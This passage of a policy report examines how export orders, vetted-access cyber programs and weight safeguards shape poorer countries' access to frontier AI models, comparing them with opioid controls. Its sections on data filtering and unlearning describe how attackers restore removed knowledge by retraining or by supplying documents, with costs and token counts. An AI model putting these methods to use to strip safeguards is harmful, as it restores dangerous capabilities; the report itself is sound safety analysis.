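Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout* predicts that other countries will either build frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese companies.

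These predictions are plausible, but Chinese open models already had more downloads than American ones before the order, so it is too early to tell how many customers will switch because of it. Few countries could build a frontier model, so for Senegal or Nepal the realistic alternative to an American supplier is a Chinese supplier or an open model from the United States or China.

A more immediate problem for companies was finding out where they used the models. Many businesses use Claude through a coding tool or sales system that sends it requests in the background. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises them to trace all such connections and check whether foreign staff or contractors can reach a restricted model through them. An outsourcing firm in Manila that works on an American client's systems could lose access this way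 even if it was never Anthropic's customer. The client might also decide it is simpler not to hire foreigners.

### Review before release since August 2026

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials and developers would also choose "trusted partners" to get the models early. Under the executive order, nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

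The administration finished the framework in August but had still not published it when Conner wrote about it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes its contents, citing people who had been briefed on it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though it defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it.

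So nobody outside the government could say whether a foreign ministry can be a trusted partner. In August the European Union declined to comment on the question and Britain didn't respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If they had no public answer, Kenya's government probably didn't have a better one.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The Center opposes the administration on most things, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion. Kessler's testimony supports them. According to S&P Global, he said companies now know that his agency can restrict how widely a model spreads if its developer ignores the executive order. A developer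 can legally refuse a review, but it would be taking a large risk with its best product.

For an ordinary user in a poorer country, a delay of up to 30 days does little harm. The secrecy is worse because a ministry can't prepare an application if it doesn't know the criteria, and can't challenge a refusal if nobody has to give a reason.

The framework excludes open models, and Axios' sources say it expressly avoids restricting them after release. The standing review therefore covers only hosted models, even though a developer can withdraw those and can't withdraw open weights. If the aim is to prevent irreversible mistakes, open weights need review more. The administration may have thought that American rules would only push users towards Chinese open models, which it can't review. That is a fair reason to exempt a model no better than Kimi, but not one that is clearly more dangerous than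 anything already public.

### Is nationality a good guide to risk?

Drug companies also sort people by country, and for pricing this works fairly well. Average income is a reasonable guide to what people can pay, and if a rich businessman in Nairobi buys discounted pills, the company loses one full-price sale. Export controls on a hosted model depend on predicting who will misuse it, and nationality is a much worse guide to that.

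Suppose, with invented figures, that a hosted model has 7 million foreign users and 3 million American users, and that one in 10,000 of the foreign users and one in 20,000 of the Americans is an attacker. Barring all foreigners would stop 700 attackers and leave the 150 American ones. It would also shut out nearly 7 million harmless people, about 10,000 for each attacker stopped. If half of the foreign attackers got in with stolen or borrowed American accounts, the ban would stop only 350 attackers and shut out about 20,000 harmless people for each.

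The order of 12 June wrongly excluded clinicians, teachers and security staff around the world, as well as some of the people best placed to repair the model. Rozenshtein warns that a strict rule on weights could bar Anthropic's own foreign researchers from working on the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could also discourage talented foreigners from joining American companies.

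A nationality rule also lets in people it shouldn't, such as an American criminal or a foreign spy who has become a permanent resident. Country restrictions have a similar gap. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, yet it alleges that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distill it. A restriction covering Zambia would keep out a student in Lusaka who follows the rules, while someone prepared to break the law could usually find an account in a permitted country.

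Checking nationality properly would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people. An IP address or a bank card is some evidence of where a user lives, but not of their citizenship. About half of Americans don't have a passport, and many of them would struggle to prove that they qualified. The checks would also give a private company a huge store of identity documents, which would attract thieves.

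Country is a more useful criterion when a developer is deciding where to put the weights. The Chinese government can compel a company in Shanghai to hand over the weights, and a data centre in a war zone is hard to protect. A developer also places weights at only a few sites, so it can inspect each one before deciding. Country should still be only one part of the assessment, because a well-guarded site in Kenya may be safer than a poorly guarded one in Texas.

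### What importing countries can learn

The immediate harm to poorer countries in June was probably slight. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and a sensible ministry would not yet have relied on it for anything important. Clinics using Opus 4.8 were unaffected. Any clinic whose software switched automatically to the newest model was most exposed. Clinics can reduce this risk by staying on a tested version and upgrading deliberately.

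A second supplier is better protection, but it costs money. Suppose a ministry would lose $5,000 a day without its model, and keeping a backup tested and ready would cost $20,000 a year. An 18-day shutdown would cost it $90,000, so the backup is worth buying if the chance of such a shutdown is above 22% a year. For a shutdown lasting a whole year, the threshold is just over 1%. The ministry should therefore worry less about another brief dispute like the one in June than about a lasting break with the supplier's government. The backup also has to be one that the same government can't cut off. A second American hosted model would be little use against a general American ban, and a Chinese one carries its own political risk.

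Hosting a closed American model locally doesn't solve the problem either. Lutnick's order covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. If Anthropic had licensed a data centre in Nairobi to run Fable 5 for East Africa, the data centre would have needed an American licence to keep serving its Kenyan customers.

Export restrictions hurt poorer countries more during the pandemic. In March 2021, as COVID-19 spread rapidly in India, the government held back vaccine exports. The Serum Institute of India was then the main supplier to COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, and it didn't resume deliveries until November. India's motive was understandable, since every dose it exported was one fewer for Indians.

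The United States gained no extra supply by cutting off Fable 5. American customers lost the model too, and so did one of the country's most valuable companies, which gave the government strong reasons to settle quickly. But Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could leave American users unaffected, and foreign customers might wait much longer than 18 days to regain access.

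## Access for approved users: controlled opioids and restricted AI models

Morphine is on the WHO's list of essential medicines, but it can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. Since 1961, most governments have let it cross borders only in approved amounts and between approved buyers and sellers. In 2026, AI developers set up schemes to approve users of models that are unusually good at hacking. Morphine is a closer comparison for these models than HIV drugs are, because diverting it harms people as well as reducing the seller's revenue.

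### How the 1961 convention works

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 UN treaty, limits opioids and some other drugs to medical and scientific use. It also recognises that countries must provide adequately for pain relief. Nearly every country belongs to it, and the 13 experts of the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) oversee it.

Every year, governments estimate how much of each controlled drug their patients will need. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) reviews and publishes the estimates, and can ask a government to explain its figures. If a government doesn't submit an estimate, the board sets one for it. The estimate limits how much the country may make and import, but a government that runs short can file a higher one during the year.

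Suppose a wholesaler in Lusaka wants five kilograms of morphine powder from a British manufacturer. The wholesaler needs a licence to trade in opioids and an import permit from the Zambian authorities. The manufacturer shows this permit to the British authorities, who check the order against Zambia's estimate of its yearly need and issue an export permit. A copy travels with the shipment. When the powder arrives, Zambian officials return the export permit with a note of the amount received, so the British authorities can tell if any is missing. Everyone who handles the drug must keep records for at least two years, and patients need a prescription.

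Under this system, opioids have rarely been diverted from the legal trade between countries. The treaty does much less to prevent careless prescribing within a country. American doctors wrote about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, during an epidemic of addiction that earlier prescribing had helped to start.

### Who gets the opioids

In 2018 a *Lancet* commission counted 298.5 tonnes of morphine-equivalent opioids distributed worldwide each year. Low-income countries received about 0.1 tonnes of this, or one part in 3,000.

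The gap has narrowed since then. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Opioids for Medical Use*, opioid supply per person rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024, and fell by 15% in high-income ones. Poorer countries still had less than 6% of the rich countries' supply per person in 2024. Based on these changes, they had less than 1.5% in 2015.

These figures combine countries such as Brazil with the poorest ones, and cover all internationally controlled opioids. For morphine alone, The Spokesman-Review cites WHO figures of 125.9 doses a day per million people in high-income countries in 2021, compared with two in low-income countries. At that rate, a low-income country of 20 million people uses about 40 doses a day, which wouldn't cover the cancer wards of one large city. Poorer countries don't need to match use in rich countries, since some of that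 use is excessive.

### How much of the shortage comes from the treaty?

The world has enough raw material to make more morphine. INCB (2026) suggests that some countries' low estimates of their needs may explain the shortage. A government that bases its estimate on last year's use can easily keep ordering too little. In a hypothetical country, 10,000 people a year die in severe pain, and each needs about six grams of morphine over the last three months of life, or about 60 kilograms in total. If the country used two kilograms last year and asks for 10% more, it will have enough for fewer than 400 patients. The INCB can question the estimate, but it can't make the government order more.

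The treaty is more flexible than many national laws. INCB (2025) notes that governments can choose among legal and administrative measures, and can use simplified procedures in humanitarian emergencies. Under these procedures, exporters can send controlled medicines without an import permit or an estimate, according to IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025).

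A national law can severely restrict medical access to opioids, as happened in India. In 1985 the country passed a narcotics law with long minimum prison sentences, and hospitals needed several licences from different offices to stock morphine. Medical use fell by more than 90% over the next twelve years, although India's obligations under the convention had not changed. Throughout this period, Indian farmers grew opium for foreign drug companies.

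A lack of money or training can also limit access to opioids. PAHO's *People with medical needs are “left behind in pain” reveals new report* describes a WHO survey with answers from 105 countries. Respondents in poorer countries more often reported irregular supplies caused by a lack of money, while more than a third in all regions reported legal barriers. Doctors who have never learned to use morphine may fear addicting their patients or going to prison. *An evaluation of a morphine public health programme*, a 2005 study of Uganda, attributes much of the under-use of morphine to such fears.

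Manufacturers earn little from morphine because it has no patent, and the permits take about as much work for five kilograms as for 500. The permit work on small orders is probably the treaty's most direct effect on small, poor countries. According to an INCB press release published by UN Ukraine, many countries struggle to buy medicines containing morphine although world stocks are sufficient.

Tramadol, a weaker opioid that the convention does not cover, gives some idea of what would happen without these controls. IASP, an association of pain specialists, reports that tramadol, codeine and tapentadol make up 87.7% of opioid consumption in poorer countries. Tramadol has also become one of the most widely misused drugs in West Africa. So international controls probably limit both supply and diversion, although doctors also prescribe tramadol more readily because it is weaker.

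Morphine use varies widely among countries under the same treaty, so national law, money and training seem to explain more of the shortage than the treaty does. Uganda widened access without leaving the treaty or weakening its main controls.

### Uganda's nurse prescribers

Hospice Africa Uganda introduced affordable oral morphine in 1993. *Pain Control in the African Context* (Merriman and Harding, 2010) gives the account of Anne Merriman, the doctor who founded the hospice. Staff dissolved imported morphine powder in water to make a medicine that patients could drink at home. It comes in two strengths, green and red, and the red is ten times stronger.

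In 1998 Ugandan officials, charities and the WHO agreed on a plan to extend the treatment to the whole country. They would train staff, rewrite the drug regulations, estimate how much morphine patients needed and ask the INCB for a larger allowance, according to *Access to pain treatment as a human right*. This dealt with the low estimates, but a larger allowance would have achieved little without people to prescribe the drug. Only doctors, dentists and vets could prescribe it, and about 90% of Ugandans lived in rural areas, where doctors were scarce.

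Uganda therefore let specially trained palliative care nurses and clinical officers prescribe morphine. *Improving access to palliative care for patients with cancer in Africa* dates this change to 2003, and *Palliative Care in Africa and the Caribbean* dates it to May 2004. The training takes nine months full-time, according to *Cancer Pain Management in Resource-Limited Settings*. The government has provided oral morphine free since 2004, and since 2011 the hospice has made it for the whole country in partnership with the government.

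The import permits, prescriptions and records remained in place. At first the government sent morphine only to districts with a trained prescriber. A weak liquid is also less attractive to a dealer than a strong tablet, even a crush-resistant one.

The programme was still small when the 2005 evaluation appeared, and Uganda's recorded morphine use was about a thirtieth of South Africa's. *Palliative care in Uganda*, which covers 2018 to 2020, reports that public hospitals provided 85% of the country's palliative care services, but foreign donors provided 94% of the funding. If the donors leave and nobody else pays for morphine powder, Uganda's trained nurses will have no morphine to give patients.

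### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta made an early attempt to limit a language model to approved users. It offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, for non-commercial use and reviewed applications case by case. About a week later somebody posted the files online, where anyone could download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others kept circulating.

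LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and nobody has publicly linked a serious attack to its leak. But approving users did almost nothing to contain the model, because each received a complete copy. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

The larger schemes of 2026 kept the weights on the servers of the developer or its cloud partners, so approved users had only hosted access.

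### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 after Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company feared that attackers would soon have similar tools, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first.

Besides the launch partners, the first 50 or so users included more than 40 organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch announcement invited applications only from people who maintain open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. A program with a million lines of code contains roughly ten million tokens, so reading it once would cost $250. But finding obscure flaws can take thousands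 of attempts, and reading it a thousand times would cost $250,000.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. About 150 more organisations joined that month from more than 15 countries, including power, water and health care companies. The announcement did not list the security requirements they had to meet. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

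The Financial Times obtained a list of 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces it. India was the only developing country on the list. The others were rich countries friendly to the United States, and none was in Africa or Latin America.

Unauthorised people had gained access to the model by then. MyBroadband notes that Bloomberg reported the breach on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. This failure of containment was much less serious than the LLaMA leak, because a company that still holds the weights can shut intruders out.

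In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program and began moving Glasswing members into it. Security staff can now apply for one of three levels of access to recent models, including Mythos 5.1. These levels come with fewer refusals than ordinary users get. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
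|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity, purpose, secure logins | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
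| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

This is a big improvement on an invitation list, since a security officer in Nairobi can at least see the rules and apply.

### OpenAI's programmes for security and biology

OpenAI has a similar security programme, Daybreak. At its Blue level, some ordinary models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Its Red level adds specialised security models and permits more sensitive testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. The most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and buying a contract does not guarantee access.

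OpenAI's programme had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September 2026, ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. These figures overstate the difference in access, because many of OpenAI's users have only the lower level of access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in May that the company's computing capacity allowed broader access than Glasswing, according to DigitalToday.

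OpenAI's separate programme for governments also began with rich countries, first the United States and Canada, then South Korea and Japan. In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine, a middle-income country under constant attack from Russian hackers. By November NATO was using up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme for biology that would give vetted institutions a less restricted model for work such as biodefence. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the one for security (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Ordinary safeguards can block a scientist's questions about a dangerous virus, so a laboratory in Kinshasa fighting an outbreak may need this kind of approval as much as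 one in Boston.

### How India got access, and lost it

Indian companies began asking for access to Mythos within days of its launch. The payment firms One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to use it to test their own systems (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos*, 2026). After the finance minister led a review of the risks, the government made access part of its bilateral talks with the United States (Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*).

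India's IT ministry spent nearly two months in talks with the US administration. The government also asked Anthropic to include CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*. Fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, got access to Mythos in June, but sources would not name them (Asia Insurance Post's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

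*Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that the US order of 12 June cut India off ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion. In early July India was still seeking access to Mythos 5, while its IT ministry tested critical software with other models. The ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, rated those models 60–70% as capable as Mythos. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) also quotes a lawyer, Nikhil Narendran, who said India should seek a transparent framework and "not settle for discretionary access".

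Some Indians thought the government should never have asked for access to Mythos. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Prakash (2026) argued in April that Washington could revoke access at any time, which it did six weeks later. He also pointed out that most successful attacks use known but unfixed flaws, so he considered a cheap open model that India can run constantly more valuable than occasional use of the best one. He cited a security firm that reproduced many of Mythos's published findings with smaller open models.

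Prakash was right about the risk of losing access. The evidence on smaller models is less convincing, because a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced that it exists. A sensible government would use open models for routine checks and apply for access to the strongest model for its most important systems.

India was better placed than almost any other developing country to get access. It is Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, and the US government wants its cooperation on technology. Still, India took two months to get access for a handful of organisations, and they lost it almost immediately. A country like Zambia could not count on even that much attention.

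### Small banks and mobile-money firms

Many people in poorer countries keep their savings with a small lender or in a mobile-money account. In July 2024 a ransomware attack on one technology company disrupted payments at nearly 300 small Indian banks. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos*, written soon after Glasswing launched, says it was unclear whether the programme's protections would reach such institutions.

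They benefit indirectly when Glasswing members fix shared software such as Linux, but nobody in the programme is likely to check code that a mobile-money company wrote itself.

Larger banks also struggled to get access. The South African bank Capitec applied for early access, according to daily.dev's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*. Capitec's chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral that banks once had months to install a security fix, then weeks, and the time was still shrinking. South Africa was not on the Financial Times' list in June. British banks had not secured access by the end of May either, and an American regulator said that banks of all sizes were worried about it (Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*).

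Small American institutions have since received much more help than foreign ones. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company will start with the United States, where it will help community banks, water companies and local governments, among others. OpenAI planned to use the subsidy within six months and to extend the scheme to unnamed "partner countries". Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million for American state, local and tribal governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*.

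An American company can reasonably begin with American institutions, which it knows and whose identities it can check. But a savings cooperative in rural Malawi has far less protection than a community bank in Ohio, which already has American regulators, deposit insurance and a choice of security firms. A week without payments could leave the cooperative's members unable to buy food.

### Who decides, and can anyone appeal?

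Under the Single Convention, every country has a recognised claim to enough opioids for its patients. The INCB publishes estimates of each country's needs, and a government can ask for more. No institution in a developing country has a similar claim to a restricted AI model. The developer chooses its users, and for the highest level of access, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. A foreign central bank may hesitate to explain its most sensitive systems to a government that also spies on other countries.

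Anthropic's estimate that an attack could affect more than 100 million people is a sensible basis for choosing the first users if the aim is to prevent the most harm overall, though it favours software with a global market. An attack that stopped every payment in Zambia would be a national disaster, but the country has only about 21 million people, about a fifth of Anthropic's figure.

The October rules don't require an applicant to be that large, but Anthropic says it may consider the legal environment where an organisation works. It also considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or force the organisation to hand over access. These risks are real, since police could order a bank's staff to use the model against journalists. But even a well-run bank can do little to change its country's laws or police, so these criteria may exclude honest firms in badly governed countries,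 where customers have the least other protection.

A rejected applicant can keep using ordinary models and reapply after seven days. Anthropic's rules describe no independent review of a refusal. Reapplying is an adequate remedy if the applicant only left out a document. But an applicant rejected because of their country needs to be told that reason and to have someone other than the original reviewer look at the case.

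Similar secrecy has affected access to ordinary models. Until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of Congo could not officially use Claude, though some used it through VPNs. The digital ministry then announced that Claude was available, following what it called official outreach to Anthropic. *The Quiet Competence of Being "Late" to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) reports that neither side explained what had changed. Another excluded country would therefore know to ask for access but would not know what to offer.

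### When the neediest applicants can't pass the checks

Many small firms can now manage the vetting for basic defensive work. Defense Access requires a paid account, proof of identity and secure logins. Red Team Access is much harder to get. A company that wants to test its own systems needs background checks, proof of its team's skills, and evidence such as an international security certificate or a year-old scheme that rewards outside researchers for finding flaws. A mobile-money firm with 40 employees may have none of these, and firms that lack them often badly need their systems tested.

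Dropping the requirements would be a mistake, because an attacker who broke into a poorly protected firm could use its account to attack others. Monitoring might catch this within hours, but an attacker with a capable model can do a lot of damage in that time.

Uganda had too few qualified doctors, so it trained and approved other people who could serve many patients. AI developers could likewise approve a national response team or a specialist company to test software for small banks. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement, in which an approved security firm can apply to run a "managed service". The firm's own staff use the model, and the customer receives only the finished report or repaired code. OpenAI does not let Daybreak users share their access with customers, but it has a separate programme for partners that sell security products and services.

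One approval could then protect many institutions. The technology company in the 2024 Indian attack served hundreds of small banks, so testing its systems would have helped more people than approving a few of the banks. However, the organization doing the testing would hold a list of weaknesses at hundreds of banks, which would make it an attractive target. It would therefore need much stronger security than any of its customers.

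It would also need money to help with repairs. Anthropic says checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. A report listing 500 flaws is of little use to a mobile-money firm with two programmers, and is dangerous if somebody steals it before the programmers finish the repairs.

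## Changing, delaying or locking the weights before sharing them

Approved users of restricted models get only hosted access. A developer that wants to share the weights themselves can lower the risk by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, waiting until defences have improved, or putting the weights on hardware that lets the recipient use them but not copy them.

### Filtering the training data

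Retraining can remove a model's refusals because developers add them after the model has learned the dangerous material. Filtering takes that material out of the training text, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch.

Some developers have tried to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Tse and colleagues cite attacks that broke leading unlearning methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

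In the best-known test of filtering, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used an AI model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stricter filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked some of the suspect documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

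The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them exam questions about the missing subject. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered model, but about as well on general knowledge. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

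The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text, since the document collection and exam they used cost more than $200,000 to make. That difficulty would stop most lone criminals but not a government. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team could restore the knowledge and republish the model for everyone else to download.

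Filtering also fails if the attacker already has the information. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it such documents.

### Later tests with medicine

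Two later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data and left the rest of each document in place. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, learned so little medicine that an unfiltered model could have matched it with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered out whole documents instead, an unfiltered model would have needed about one thirtieth of the computing to match the result. The word-by-word filter left the model close to guessing on two medical exams but did not noticeably hurt its results in other subjects.

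Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) combined filtering with a second method. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to make it better at predicting text. After every 50 normal training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train the model on before it predicted medical articles as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

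| Safeguard, in a model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| The same filter, plus unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents, plus the backward steps | 2.09 million tokens |

The backward steps made the filter about 20 times harder to undo. But 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 20 novels, and anyone can download far more medical writing. It is also less than 1% of the 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The two studies measured different abilities, and predicting medical articles is easier to relearn than answering specialist exam questions, so neither figure measures the strength of filtering in general.

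The advantage of the backward steps grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is more than 2,000 times larger than the largest model Glarou and Jaggi trained.

### How Moonshot cut Kimi's hacking skills

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot noticed the model getting better at breaking into software as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the text used midway through training and to security exercises among the later practice tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming material.

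Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these results:

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
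| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and even K3 was dangerous if misused. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it a way into the network. The systems of many ministries and small banks in poorer countries would fit that description.

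The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever hacking ability K3 had. Second, hacking is mostly programming, so a model that can repair a complicated program already has most of the skills needed to break one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

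Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capability, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). It defends the release by saying K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a weak argument, because the developers of those models can watch for attackers and close their accounts. In the more relevant comparison, with DeepSeek, Kimi was a slightly worse hacking tool after the cuts but would have been a better one without them. If Moonshot's test is fair, the cuts kept the company from giving attackers a better tool than they already had.

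Moonshot may also have been motivated by the export controls that China proposed a week earlier, which would ban exports of technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict tools that find flaws automatically. Publishing a with-and-without comparison was still useful, and other developers of open models should do the same.

### What doctors and defenders lose

A security officer checking a mobile-money app looks for the same flaws as a thief, so if K3.1 Pro finds fewer of them, it becomes less useful to both. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and poorer countries have plenty of it. The loss from a 9.5-point cut is probably small, but a filter that really removed the skill would leave defenders in those countries dependent on approval from Anthropic or OpenAI.

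The loss could be worse in biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no damage to general knowledge or to school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because the subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous material. A laboratory in Kinshasa needs both subjects when it is fighting Ebola.

A filtered model can still use documents that someone gives it. This is a weakness of filtering, but it means the laboratory could partly solve its problem by downloading the public model and supplying its own papers on Ebola. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hosted models, where the host gives trusted users access to a library of sensitive material. Supplying papers would work less well for a nurse who doesn't know which paper to look for.

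A well-filtered model gives a developing country nearly everything that public weights offer, including offline use and freedom from foreign shutdowns. The country may lack specialist help in the filtered subjects, and it still needs its own computers and engineers.

### OxyContin's harder tablets

Drug companies have also changed products to make them harder to misuse. OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that releases its dose over about 12 hours. People misused it by crushing the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets with ones that were hard to crush and turned into a gel when wet. Patients who swallowed them as prescribed got the same pain relief.

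Cicero, Ellis and Surratt surveyed more than 2,500 Americans entering treatment for opioid dependence and found that the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% to 13% in under two years. But about a quarter of those who had tried both versions had found a way around the new design, and many others switched to different opioids, most often heroin.

Heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Alpert, Powell and Pacula estimated in 2018 that the new tablets could account for up to 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths after 2010. A year later, Evans, Lieber and Power found roughly one extra heroin death for each death the new tablets prevented. The exact share is uncertain because other things, including the heroin supply, were changing at the same time. But the new tablets clearly did much less good than the fall in OxyContin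 misuse suggests.

A developer that filters its model can make the same mistake by counting only misuse of its own product. Anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak for an attack can download DeepSeek's model instead. This substitution should do less harm than the switch from OxyContin to heroin, though. Heroin was far more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, while DeepSeek's model is only slightly better at hacking than Kimi. People dependent on opioids also desperately needed a substitute, whereas some would-be hackers will just give up.

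The new tablets also helped Purdue's business. In April 2013, as patents on the original version were running out, the US Food and Drug Administration refused to accept generic copies of the original because it was easier to abuse. An AI company with a filtered model could likewise ask its government to ban unfiltered rivals. The request might be justified, but officials should do their own tests of the rival models before agreeing.

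### How long would a delay need to be?

A developer can also keep a model's weights private while defenders prepare. If the model is good at hacking, defenders have to find the flaws it could exploit, then write and test fixes, and every organisation that runs the software has to install them. Google's security researchers normally give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. A delay of four months is therefore a reasonable minimum for well-run organisations.

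Many organisations take much longer to install repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows that an American intelligence agency had been secretly exploiting. A group published the agency's tool in April. In May, two months after the repair became available, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

In an invented example, a large bank patches half of its remaining vulnerable computers every month, while a ministry in a poor country takes six months to do the same. After three months, about 13% of the bank's computers are still vulnerable, compared with 71% of the ministry's. The bank gets below 5% after just over four months and the ministry after 26.

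No developer can hold back rival models for 26 months, and open models are improving quickly at hacking. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3, released in summer 2026, as substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open models Irregular had tested before.

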